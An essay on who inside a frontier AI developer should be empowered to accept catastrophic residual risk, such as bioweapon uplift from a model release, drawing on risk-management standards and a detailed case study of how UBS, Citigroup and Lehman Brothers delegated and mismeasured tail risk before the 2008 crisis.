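# Who Inside an AI Developer Should Be Allowed to Accept Catastrophic Risk

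## What accepting a risk means and who could be given the power

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test new models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when they find them. The safeguards reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Someone then decides whether to go ahead despite the remaining risk.

Suppose a company has a model ready for release. In testing, biologists found that it could help a person with modest training through several steps in making a biological weapon. The company trained the model to refuse such requests, put a filter on its answers and hired specialists to try to get round both. The specialists mostly failed. The safety team now estimates that releasing the model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the next year, of someone using it to build a biological weapon and kill a great many people. Competitors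 are about to release their own models. Another three months of work on the filter might halve that risk, or might do nothing.

The case is hypothetical but plausible. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use a similar one, in which a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They point out that a company necessarily accepts some risk in every "go/no-go" decision, whether to release a system or to start a large training run.

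### Residual risk and its acceptance

The one chance in 10,000 is a residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Residual risk can contain unidentified risk, according to the international standard vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. The safety team's figure covers the routes to a weapon that its testers thought of, but the residual risk also includes routes that nobody thought of, which no estimate includes.

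Accepting a risk means deciding to go ahead knowing that a stated residual risk remains. The standard defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", so an executive who approves the release without having seen the estimate has not accepted the risk in this sense. The standard also makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review, so the company should reopen the decision if, for example, someone publishes a way around the filter.

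*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook procedure. A company compares its risk estimate with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again, and it releases the product only when the risk is acceptable. But according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), developers who never state how much risk they will tolerate still set a tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose. For example, an engineer might set a filter to catch 99% of dangerous answers instead of 99.9% because the stricter setting keeps blocking chemistry students. That may multiply the residual risk by ten, without anyone calling it a risk decision. Developers can also accept risk before release. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their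 most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

A risk owner is the named person answerable for managing a particular risk. Here it might be the head of the team that works on biological misuse, who keeps the filter running and watches for attempts to beat it. Managing the risk does not by itself include the right to declare that one in 10,000 is low enough, but the two are easily confused. Campos and colleagues, for example, treat risk owners as the senior managers who take the risk decisions. Under decentralized risk ownership, a company deliberately combines the two, so the units that create risks may also accept them within set limits.

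### Why rare and severe risks are a special case

Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely but very large loss. If the attack in the example would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll of the release is ten deaths. But in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 there is no attack, and in the remaining case 100,000 people die.

This makes it hard to learn from experience. If the risks are independent, a manager who approves 50 such releases has a 99.5% chance of a clean record. If the true risk were ten times higher, one in 1,000 per release, the chance would still be about 95%. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence that the manager's estimates were good. A company can let a unit accept ordinary risks, count the losses and take the power away if the unit decides badly, but with tail risks it may have no losses to count until it is too late.

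### Appetite and limits

Companies that delegate the power to accept risk usually try to limit the danger by deciding in advance how much risk can be taken. Risk appetite is the kinds and amount of risk an organization has decided in advance to take. A risk limit is a measurable ceiling on the risk a unit may take without asking someone higher up. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) mainly for the largest banks. Under these principles, an institution's board of directors approves a risk appetite for the whole institution, and limits divide it among the business lines.

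An AI company could copy this. Its board might accept a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass killing, across everything the company does, and let the product division accept up to one in 20,000 for any single release. The model in the example would then fall within the company's appetite but exceed the division's limit, so the division would have to ask for approval. Ten such releases in a year would use up the whole appetite. But Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' safety policies tend to treat risks one at a time and often omit or only imply how to judge the total.

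Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". Neither figure is directly comparable with the example, where a single event could kill thousands, but the possibility of so many deaths hardly makes a risk of one in 10,000 more acceptable.

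The larger difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the AI risk nearly as confidently as aircraft engineers measure theirs. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of it highly unreliable. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, and use numerical risk thresholds to help set them. They also acknowledge that a numerical threshold may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. If the product division both estimates the risk and has to stay under the limit, it can change a figure of one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 without changing the filter. The power to accept a risk is therefore much more useful to a unit that also controls how the risk is measured.

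### The three lines model

The usual answer to that problem is to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett 2023) works out how an AI company could do this using the three lines model. In the first line, research and product teams would assess the model, build the safeguards and manage the risk, with ultimate responsibility resting on an executive such as the chief technology officer. In the second, a separate risk team under a chief risk officer (CRO) would lend them expertise and challenge their work. In the third, internal auditors, who report to the board, would check whether the other two were doing their jobs. In the example, the auditors might ask how hard anyone had tried to beat the filter.

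The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes the best-known version. Under its 2020 text, the board determines the appetite for risk, and the units that deliver the product are responsible for managing risk. Internal auditors stay out of management's decisions to protect their independence. A July 2026 revision, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is addressed mainly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure.

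The model is clearer about who manages a risk than about who may accept one. A board that sets a risk appetite and a product head who works within it can each assume that the other accepted the one-in-10,000 risk. Schuett quotes an older complaint from Davies and Zhivitskaya that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it, yet Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He takes its popularity as weak evidence in its favour, but even that may be too generous, since companies also copy one another and follow regulators' recommendations.

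### Five powers

People who argue about who should "control" a release often have different powers in mind. Suppose the CRO in the example thinks the filter needs three more months. If she can only advise, she can write a memo, but the chief executive may release the model anyway. If she holds a veto, she can block the release until she is satisfied, but she cannot order a release over the chief executive's objection. If she has the power to decide, she can release the model or hold it back, and she bears the blame for either choice. A power to reverse would let her withdraw the model after someone else had released it. If she has only a right to be told afterwards, she learns of the release, perhaps with a copy of the estimate, too late to affect it.

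The value of being able to reverse a decision depends on how the model was released. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though users keep any instructions they already got from it. It cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download. With tail risks, the catastrophe itself may also be the first clear sign that the decision was bad.

Formal powers can also be weaker in practice. The Financial Stability Board found that at some banks, senior managers approved the statement of risk appetite while the bank's board only "received" or "noted" it. Boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better. The Financial Stability Board told bank supervisors to look at minutes and talk to directors to make sure that a board had not just rubber-stamped what management recommended. A board that does so has the formal power to decide, but management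 has in fact already made the decision. A safety officer's veto can also become a formality if the chief executive is free to dismiss her for using it.

### Five candidates for the power to decide

The product or research team knows the AI model and its safeguards best, and also has the most to gain from shipping. Schuett considers it an advantage of the three lines model that the people closest to a risk are responsible for managing it. But he also lists some of the three lines model's past failures, drawing on Arndorfer and Minto, and one is that risk-takers who had to trade profits against lower risk had incentives to put profits first.

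The chief executive can act quickly and weigh the release against everything else the company is doing, but is also responsible for the company's commercial success and sees mostly what subordinates choose to report. Campos and colleagues describe how incentives to report good news at each level of management can leave the people at the top with a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk.

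A developer could let a safety or risk officer decide, since her job is to manage risk rather than bring in revenue. The company would then lose its independent critic, because nobody can credibly challenge their own decision. Campos and colleagues fully accept this objection, so their chief risk officer (CRO) advises and challenges senior managers but takes no risk decisions. The Financial Stability Board is less strict and has the CRO approve limits for business lines together with the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The business lines then take risks within those limits.

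A board of directors, or its risk committee, can overrule or replace the chief executive, but non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Campos and colleagues want board oversight because the board is responsible for considering the longer term. It is less clear whether a board can go beyond oversight and judge a technical estimate such as the one in the example.

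That leaves an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent panel. It could act for the people who would die in the attack, who have no say inside the company, but it would know less about the model than any insider. Schuett warns that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that an audit typically covers a single point in time. Koessler and colleagues still call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", and Campos and colleagues agree, citing the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for the whole aviation industry. Both papers are discussing how much risk is tolerable in general, and a regulator could set that limit while leaving the decision on each release to the company.

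A company can divide the five powers among several candidates. For example, the chief executive could decide, a safety officer could veto the decision and the board could reverse it. The choice of who decides still matters most, because the others can only react to what that person proposes.

### Why look at banks

Banks faced this problem long before AI developers existed. They let trading desks and lending units accept risks within limits, including some rare and severe ones. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, public inquiries set out in detail who had known of the fatal risks and who had approved them, which outsiders seldom learn about a company. The rules also changed after the crisis. Schuett recounts that regulators turned their attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and began to recommend the three lines model. We can therefore compare how banks fared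 before and after these changes.

That record can help us judge whether a company can trust the units that create risks to accept rare, severe ones. The answer depends largely on what the people above those units knew. If the desks ran risks that their superiors had not heard of and would have refused, that is a reason to move the decision upwards. If chief executives and boards knew of the risks and approved them, moving the decision upwards would have changed little, and the case for giving it to someone outside the company becomes stronger. The losses may also have come from positions well inside limits that everyone had agreed to. In that case the measurements were at fault, and a different person relying on the same numbers might well have made the same decision.

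## How banks delegated risk-taking before 2008

Large banks in the late 1990s held far more positions than their directors could examine. The directors approved limits on risk instead, and managers divided those limits among business units and then among individual traders. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities* (1998), part of a manual for its examiners, treats this as sound practice, with the board and senior management deciding how much risk the whole bank can bear.

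### From the board to the trader

The *Organization Regulations* of the Swiss bank UBS (2006) set out the upper part of such a chain. The board of directors defined how much risk the bank could carry. The Chairman's Office, made up of the chairman and vice chairmen, acted as the board's risk committee. It approved the main limits within the board's figures and decided how much authority to pass to the Group Executive Board, the bank's top managers. The Group Executive Board could delegate approval powers to one of its members or to another officer if the Chairman's Office ratified the delegation. The head of each division, such as the investment bank, sat on the Group Executive Board and answered for the division's "results and risks".

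In an invented example with simpler numbers, a bank's board decides that the bank can stand to lose $200 million on a bad day. Senior managers set a group limit of $150 million for all trading and give the investment banking division $100 million of it. The division gives its corporate bond desk a limit of $8 million, and the head of the desk gives one trader a limit of $2 million. The trader can buy and sell all day without asking anyone, as long as the measured risk stays under $2 million.

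Banks used several kinds of limit together. The Federal Reserve listed some that cap the size of a position and others that cap the loss it may build up over a day, week or month before senior managers must step in. The Federal Reserve also advised that a bank should generally not trade a new product until senior management and the risk, legal, accounting and audit staff understood it. Once a desk had approval to trade a kind of product, the limits governed how much of it the desk could hold.

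### Who could approve an excess

Suppose the trader with the $2 million limit wants to take a position that counts as $3 million. Some banks gave head traders wide discretion to divide limits among their staff, so the head of the desk may be able to transfer an unused $1 million of a colleague's limit to the trader.

If the whole desk was going to exceed its $8 million limit, its head could not approve the excess alone. The Federal Reserve expected traders to get at least oral approval beforehand from a senior manager outside the trading area, and it expected the bank to record that approval in writing. It also accepted that "limits need not be absolute", but if managers repeatedly approved excesses, senior management was supposed to deal with it.

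At UBS, the Chairman's Office decided on temporary exceptions to the highest limits. It could let a single executive vice chairman approve them and report at its next meeting. In urgent cases, the Chairman's Office could also take most decisions that belonged to the full board and inform the board afterwards, as soon as possible.

UBS also gave a member of the Chairman's Office, who sat with the executives' risk subcommittee, a veto over any single transaction that he thought might violate the bank's risk principles. If the executives disagreed with a veto, the chairman and the chief executive had to try to settle the matter together, and if they couldn't, the Chairman's Office decided. For positions the bank already held, the member could only call for a review. A desk might therefore build up a large position through hundreds of ordinary trades without making any single trade that he would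 veto.

These arrangements placed a lot of trust in the Chairman's Office. The Swiss shareholder group Ethos (2008) later asked the UBS board whether the people who controlled risk had been independent of those who managed it. Ethos pointed out that the Chairman's Office, which had three executive members until October 2007, was responsible for both. UBS had given the office "ultimate authority for credit, market and other risk-related matters".

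The system also depended on limits being tight enough for traders to reach them. The Federal Reserve's *Overview* warns that very large limits can bypass normal reporting lines, because a position can grow without anyone bringing it to senior management's attention. If limits are too tight, traders exceed them so often that nobody takes them seriously.

### Why banks let the desks decide

Banks had good reasons to give desks this much authority, and the most obvious was the number of decisions. According to UBS's *Annual Report* for 2006, its investment bank alone employed about 21,900 people in 36 countries. The Group Executive Board normally met at least once a month. If the board had reserved even one trade in a thousand for itself, it would have had time for little else, and it would probably have approved most of those trades on a subordinate's recommendation.

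Many decisions also could not wait for a committee. A client who asks a bank for a price on $50 million of bonds wants an answer within minutes and will otherwise go to a competitor. Speed is just as important for reducing risk. When prices start to fall, a trader who needs a committee's approval to sell may lose more during the wait than the committee's review could save.

The trading desk also usually knew more about its risks than senior managers did. In *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives and Bank Trading Activities* (1999), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US supervisor of national banks, observed that traders generally know most about where their portfolios are vulnerable. A trader sees which buyers have stopped calling and which hedge no longer works. Much of that never gets into a report, so a senior manager who overrules the trader on the basis of the report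 may well make the worse decision.

Finally, delegation made it clear whom to blame. When a division head chooses the risks and gets both the profits and the losses, the bank can judge the head by the result. In lending, UBS charged its divisions in advance for expected losses, then charged or refunded the difference from actual losses over three years. If headquarters had approved each loan, a division could have blamed headquarters for the losses. An undated UBS presentation on operational risk described risk control as "not a police force" and said its job was to make sure that managers at the right level made the decisions.

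The case for delegating decisions to traders is strong for ordinary trading but weaker for tail risk, where good results are little evidence of good judgment. A bank can usually take a week to decide whether to insure others against a market collapse, so speed is rarely a reason to leave that decision to a trader. The trader may know the contracts better than anyone else, but has probably never seen them pay out.

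The Federal Reserve let banks accept tail risks, provided that somebody in management knew what they were accepting. Its examiners were to check that management had considered the largest losses that might arise, even in scenarios it thought remote. Limits did not have to reflect the worst case, and a bank was not necessarily imprudent to hold positions that would lose a great deal in a remote event. But it did need some idea of how large the loss could be and how it would respond.

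### Value at risk

Banks increasingly set limits like the trader's $2 million in terms of value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small set share of days, such as 1%. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $5 million at the 99% level should lose less than $5 million on 99 days out of 100. As the OCC warned, VaR does not measure how much the portfolio might lose on the hundredth day.

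To calculate VaR, a bank can take the price changes from, say, each of the last 500 trading days and work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each. The VaR is roughly the fifth-worst result, which marks off the worst 1% of days. Other methods simulate price changes or derive them from a statistical formula. All of these methods put bonds, currencies and shares on a single scale, so a bank could divide one group limit among very different desks.

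Two desks in the invented bank each have a VaR limit of $1 million. One trades government bonds. Its results go up and down every day, and it loses more than $1 million on two or three days a year, so its VaR is $1 million. If it doubles its positions, its VaR doubles and exceeds the limit, and the head of the desk has to explain the breach to someone outside trading.

The other desk sells insurance against a wave of defaults on highly rated bonds. It collects premiums of $2 million a year, or $8,000 per trading day. If the defaults happen, it must pay $100 million. Suppose the chance of that is one in 5,000 on any trading day, an average of about once in 20 years. The desk then loses money on far fewer than 1% of days, so its 99% VaR is zero.

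The desk can now sell ten times as much insurance. It earns $20 million a year and could lose $1 billion, five times what the board thought the bank could afford to lose on a bad day. Its VaR is still zero, so it is within its limit and needs no approval.

At the original size, the business loses money on average, with an expected payout of $5 million a year against $2 million in premiums. Yet the desk makes a profit in about 19 years out of 20, and its managers may have been promoted several times before a losing year. The economist Raghuram Rajan warned in 2005 that pay based on such results encourages people to take hidden tail risks.

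A real desk of this kind would have some VaR, because the market price of the insurance moves a little from day to day. But if the bank calculates VaR from a calm period, those movements will be small, and the desk can still grow very large within its limit. VaR also depends on the time horizon. Over a full year, the chance of a payout in the example is about 5%, so a one-year VaR at the 99% level would be almost the whole $100 million. The bank would get that figure only if its model used the right probability, which would be hard to estimate from a few years without a payout.

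### Risk appetite before 2008

In principle, the board's risk appetite should have stopped the insurance desk, since no board would knowingly have approved a possible loss of $1 billion. But the term was often used loosely. Under the 2004 framework for enterprise risk management from COSO, a US group sponsored by accounting and auditing associations, an organization could describe its appetite as "high", "moderate" or "low". A bank couldn't hold a trader to a "moderate" appetite without first translating it into a specific limit, and that limit would have the same weaknesses as the risk measure it was based on.

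UBS had both a general statement of its risk appetite and a numerical limit. Its *Annual Report* said the bank aimed for an "appropriate balance between risk and return", which could be consistent with almost any position. But each year the board compared the bank's exposure with its risk capacity and set a ceiling on how much of the main limits the bank could use in total. UBS calculated risk capacity largely from past and forecast revenues and costs, so a run of profitable years would tend to make the bank look able to bear more risk. UBS also limited the losses it might suffer under stress, and acknowledged that "quantification does not always tell the whole story". Its risk appetite could therefore restrain a trading desk, but only as far as the bank's measurements captured what the desk was doing.

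Many banks also used economic capital, their own estimate of how much capital they needed to survive very bad losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Some banks assigned capital to each division based on VaR and judged the division by its return on that capital, a practice that the Federal Reserve's *Overview* also covers. The insurance desk earns $2 million a year and would be assigned almost no capital, so its return would be very high, and a bank that moves resources to its most efficient units would encourage it to expand. An estimate of economic capital over a full year could have caught the problem, but again only if the model included a realistic chance of default.

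Some boards approved risk limits without having thought through what it would be like to lose that much. After the market turmoil of 1997 and 1998, the OCC found that executives and boards at several institutions "did not have the loss tolerance they thought they had" under the VaR limits they had approved. The losses were within the acceptable range, but some outsiders took them as evidence that the banks could not control their risks.

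### The warnings and the defence

Supervisors were meanwhile giving banks' own models a larger role. The US Federal Reserve required banks under its market risk rule to base their general capital charge for market risk on an internal VaR model that it had approved. National supervisors agree on common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its Basel II proposals also allowed banks to use internal models and ratings to help determine how much capital to hold against bad loans and operational failures.

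*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) told the committee that VaR was the wrong tool for this. An asset with a VaR of $1 million might lose at most $1.1 million or as much as $100 million, and VaR would not distinguish between the two. The paper also pointed out that a bank could legally exploit this. For example, a desk could sell options that pay out only in a crash and use the money to buy protection against moderate losses, which would lower its VaR but increase its worst possible loss.

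They also noted that a bank should expect its daily losses to exceed a 99% VaR about 2.5 times a year, but the capital was meant to prevent failures of the banking system, which are extremely rare. A good record at predicting the third-worst day of the year is weak evidence that a bank can predict the worst day in 20 years.

They also object that when extreme losses are common enough, the VaR of a whole portfolio can be larger than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two desks each have a 0.7% chance of losing $10 million on a given day, independently of each other, and otherwise break even. Each has a 99% VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses is about 1.4%, so together they have a 99% VaR of $10 million. A division head who keeps every desk within its limit therefore cannot assume that the division's VaR is within the sum of those limits.

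Daníelsson and colleagues also worried about the effects of many firms obeying similar limits. In 1998 many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened, their stop-loss orders and hedges made them sell at the same time, and in October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Each trader could have been well within a limit based on calmer markets, because the model assumed that its users could not affect prices. The group cited simulations in which VaR rules could cause a market collapse that would not otherwise have happened. Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning that Basel II might increase risk both for individual banks and for the system.

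Supporters of internal models argued, reasonably, that the alternative was worse. Hall's *Basel II* explains that the committee's 1988 rules had fallen behind the banks' own risk management, and that banks had found ways to reduce the capital they needed under them. *The Supervisory Approach* (Ward, 2002) criticizes the move towards banks' own estimates but explains the reasoning behind it, which is that the world is too complex for fixed rules to describe well and that the rules become obsolete as it changes. Even Daníelsson and colleagues agreed that devolving risk assessment was beneficial in principle. They wanted better models and a strong role for supervisors, though they doubted that supervisors could match the specialists banks were hiring.

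The OCC also reported that firm-wide VaR calculations had "performed quite well" at several institutions during the turmoil of 1997 and 1998. To address extreme losses, its approach was to keep VaR and add stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in an extreme scenario, however improbable. Traders would contribute their knowledge of the portfolio, and risk staff would look for the scenarios that could cause the largest losses.

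A stress test would have immediately exposed the insurance desk's risk. It only required asking what the desk would pay if the bonds defaulted, without estimating the probability of default. But the OCC observed that banks might be reluctant to spend money on measuring events that management believed would never happen. It also asked banks only to consider setting limits on losses in a stress test, either as hard limits or as levels that would trigger action by management.

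The OCC was more definite about who should decide. It said senior management should review and approve any decision not to reduce a material exposure identified in a stress test. So as early as 1999, a supervisor was advising banks that a desk should not accept a large tail risk on its own authority, even if the desk was within its VaR limit.

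## Who accepted the risks that failed in 2007 to 2009

Eight years after the OCC gave that advice, UBS's senior managers could not review the bank's largest tail risk because they did not know the bank had taken it. According to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on its investigation, UBS did not understand the extent and nature of its exposure to risky American mortgages until early August 2007. By mid-2008 it had written down about $42.8 billion.

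The most senior executives at Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, knew that the firm was exceeding its risk limits and chose to carry on. The bank lost enormous sums on American property and went bankrupt in September 2008.

### How top-rated securities could become worthless

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Banks pooled thousands of them and sold the right to the payments in slices. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest slice took the losses first, then the next one up. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) bought slices of many pools, often slices near the bottom, and divided the payments on them into new slices. The top slice, called super senior, lost money only after every slice below it had lost everything.

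Suppose a CDO buys one slice from each of 100 mortgage pools. Each slice starts to lose money when losses on its pool pass 4%, and is worthless when they reach 6%. The CDO's own super-senior slice is its top 60%, so it is safe until the CDO has lost 40% of its value. If ten pools do badly, the super-senior slice loses nothing. But if house prices fall across the whole country, losses may rise in all 100 pools together. When losses in every pool reach 4.8%, the CDO has lost 40% and the super-senior slice is still untouched, but by 6% the super-senior slice is worthless.

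Rating agencies gave these slices AAA, their highest grade. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission pointed out that a AAA rating on a super-senior CDO did not mean the same thing as one on a company's or government's bonds, because the protection underneath the CDO could shrink suddenly. The agencies had not allowed for this. Michael Hsu, a former US bank supervisor, argues in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that markets and regulators made a category error by treating very different kinds of AAA securities as "close enough" to count as equally safe.

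### UBS and the position missing from its reports

UBS's investment bank had a desk that assembled CDOs and sold them to investors. At its peak the desk had 35 to 40 staff, according to a press article reposted on iTulip. Investors did not much want the super-senior slices, which paid very little interest, so the desk kept them. It held about $50 billion of them by the time the crisis began. They eventually cost UBS about $21.7 billion, its largest single source of loss.

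UBS lent to all its businesses on the same cheap terms, which let the desk make money even on securities that paid so little. The profit on each dollar was tiny, so the position had to be huge. At a margin of a tenth of a percentage point over its funding cost, a $50 billion position would make $50 million a year, and UBS would need more than 400 years at that rate to earn back what it lost.

The bank's limits did not stop this. UBS treated the slices as adding nothing to its value at risk, so the key internal risk reports left them out. Senior managers also saw only net figures, which omitted any position that counted as hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, which on a $1 billion holding would be $20 million to $40 million, but the whole holding still disappeared from the managers' figures. A simple limit on the face value of such positions would have caught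 the problem, but most of the business lines had none. CNNMoney's *How UBS came undone* (2008) quotes UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, in which the bank admitted that it also had no overall limit on the securities it was storing for future CDOs.

Some people at UBS had the power to refuse certain transactions, which required prior approval, but the desk sought that approval one deal at a time and late in the process. For some of the hedges, UBS began the approval process only after the desk had the securities on its books, and the Swiss commission thought this may have made the holding "a kind of 'fait accompli'". A review of the whole business as a new activity might have produced a ceiling. UBS was preparing one for the hedges in mid-2007 and dropped it when the market collapsed. In March 2007 the executives' risk subcommittee had also declined, for the time being, to set hard limits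 on how much of the balance sheet each business could use.

It is unclear whether the bank's leaders would have refused the risk if they had known about it. They had been willing to turn business away, repeatedly rejecting the investment bank's requests for higher limits and for various loans to heavily indebted companies. The board and the Group Executive Board also had a conservative risk appetite, at least on paper. But the board had set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank, and almost everyone believed in the AAA rating. One exception was the internal audit department, which told the risk subcommittee that such securities could lose their protection quickly. The subcommittee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions but got the results after the crisis began.

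The desk apparently believed that it was safe. The commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. This is hard to reconcile with CNNMoney's account of the shareholder report, in which the desk disregarded its own analysis of the CDO market in the second quarter of 2007 and bought billions of dollars more. The explanation may be that the desk expected trouble only in the lower slices. UBS's own research analysts published pessimistic material on subprime loans but did not expect AAA securities to suffer either.

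Lanka Business Online reports that UBS also faulted its market risk team for failing to "challenge" the desk sufficiently even as its subprime holdings grew. The commission described traders who regarded risk checks as tedious and obstructive and pressed controllers daily to approve things quickly.

The evidence that UBS's leaders did not know about the risks comes largely from people with an interest in saying so. UBS wrote the first account of its own failure and did not try to establish who was individually responsible. The commission confirmed that account, but it supervised the bank and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger. Still, it conducted its own interviews with people at the bank, and the way UBS compiled its reports makes it easy to believe that the leaders did not know. The commission did not accept ignorance as an excuse and found that UBS had violated the legal requirement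 of proper business conduct.

### Citigroup and the risk nobody would have questioned

Citigroup, then one of the largest American banks, had a similar problem. Its internal risk review counted $55 billion of subprime-related exposure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), the US government's official inquiry, broke down that figure in a letter to the bank's lawyer. About $13 billion was ordinary subprime exposure, $16 billion was super-senior CDO slices that Citigroup owned directly, and $27 billion came from guarantees known as liquidity puts and par puts. The last two add up to the $43 billion of supposedly safe securities that damaged the bank most.

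A liquidity put is a promise to buy something back if nobody else will. Some CDOs funded their top slice by borrowing from investors for a few weeks or months at a time, and Citigroup promised to step in if those investors stopped lending. Until then, the bank collected fees and appeared not to own the securities. In 2007 the investors stopped lending, and Citigroup had to take on the securities when nobody else would. A manager who looked only at what the bank owned would not have seen this risk until it was too late to refuse it.

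Charles Prince, the chief executive from 2003 to 2007, told the inquiry that he had not known about the build-up. According to HousingWire, he testified that if someone had told him the bank was putting $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention". In a prepared statement, also quoted by HousingWire, he said that the bank's risk managers, its regulators and other banks had all thought the securities carried virtually no risk.

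Prince had obvious reasons to say that he did not know and that everyone else had made the same mistake. His remark about his attention is easier to believe because it is less flattering to him. If it is true, reporting the position to the chief executive would have changed nothing, because he would have seen 2% of the balance sheet in the safest category and moved on.

Citigroup's risk officers had some power over how the bank measured risk. Barnes (2010), a market-risk officer, testified to the inquiry that his department discussed the severity of stress tests with the traders but had final responsibility for setting it. The CDO desk valued its own positions, and a separate finance group checked the values. The bank valued super-senior slices by looking at the yields on similar AAA slices that had recently been priced. The Swiss commission observed that late in the boom the business worked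 only because UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep slices that others found unattractive. Prices in such a market are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would pay for $43 billion of these slices.

Citigroup's senior managers were also more involved than Prince's testimony suggests. According to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*, Thomas Maheras, a former co-head of the investment bank, testified that the bank had decided to increase its exposure to mortgage securities and similar products after commissioning a consultants' study. Senior managers believed that CDOs offered long-term growth. They had therefore approved the expansion, even if they did not know how much tail risk the desk had kept. Another witness, Richard Bowen, said he had warned the bank's risk team about bad loans as early as 2006.

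### Lehman Brothers and the limits that moved

Lehman's executives received much better warnings. Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed with the bankruptcy court's approval, investigated the firm's collapse. His *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes how Lehman decided in 2006 to invest far more of its own money in commercial property, private companies and loans for corporate takeovers. The strategy came from the firm's highest officers, mainly the chief executive, Richard Fuld, the president, Joseph Gregory, and the head of investment banking, Hugh McGee.

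Lehman expressed its risk appetite as the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. At the end of 2006 it raised this limit for the whole firm from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. To justify the higher figure, the firm changed how it calculated the limit. The old method would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

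In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in the apartment company Archstone. The deal included a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone's equity, which Lehman planned to sell to other investors. Lehman left the stake out of its risk calculation until August. Once it included the stake, it was clearly over its risk limit, and it stayed over for several months. It then raised the limit again, to $4 billion by December 2007.

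Lehman also had a limit on the size of any single takeover loan. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the business that made the loans, wanted to keep it, but Fuld, Gregory and McGee overruled them. By July 2007 the firm had agreed to about 30 deals that exceeded the limit on possible losses, some by a factor of six. On 24 of the largest, it had committed roughly $10 billion more than the limit allowed. The head of the committee that evaluated the loans told Antoncic he liked all of the deals under consideration, and she replied that he could like individual deals but not all of them at once.

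The heads of the units closest to the loans were thus among those who wanted to take less risk. Michael Gelband, who ran the fixed income division, also opposed several of the deals. Fuld suspected a squabble over profits, with some reason, because fixed income had to hold the loans but received only half the income from them. Investment banking got the other half and bore none of the risk. If Gelband's division, which bore the risk, had made the final decision, Lehman would probably have made fewer of these loans.

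Lehman's stress tests, however, left out investments in commercial property and private companies, which had been a small part of the firm's business when it designed the tests. They also left out promised takeover loans until late 2007, apparently by mistake. In experimental tests in 2008, staff added the property and private company investments. One test showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from those investments. Another showed $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from them. Nobody shared these results with senior management. Fuld and his colleagues knew that they were exceeding their limits, but they may not have known how much they could lose.

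Antoncic could advise against a deal but could not block it. Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that her department reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007. Newspapers reported that Lehman removed both her and Gelband in 2007 because of their opposition.

Lehman's board could have refused to take more risk. In January 2007 executives told the directors about the higher limit and the plan to invest more of the firm's money, and the directors agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. The executives later told the board that the firm had exceeded its overall limit, but not always by how much or for how long, and they did not explain what the stress tests left out. Directors generally said afterwards that they would have liked to know more about serious, lasting problems but would not necessarily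 have acted on the information.

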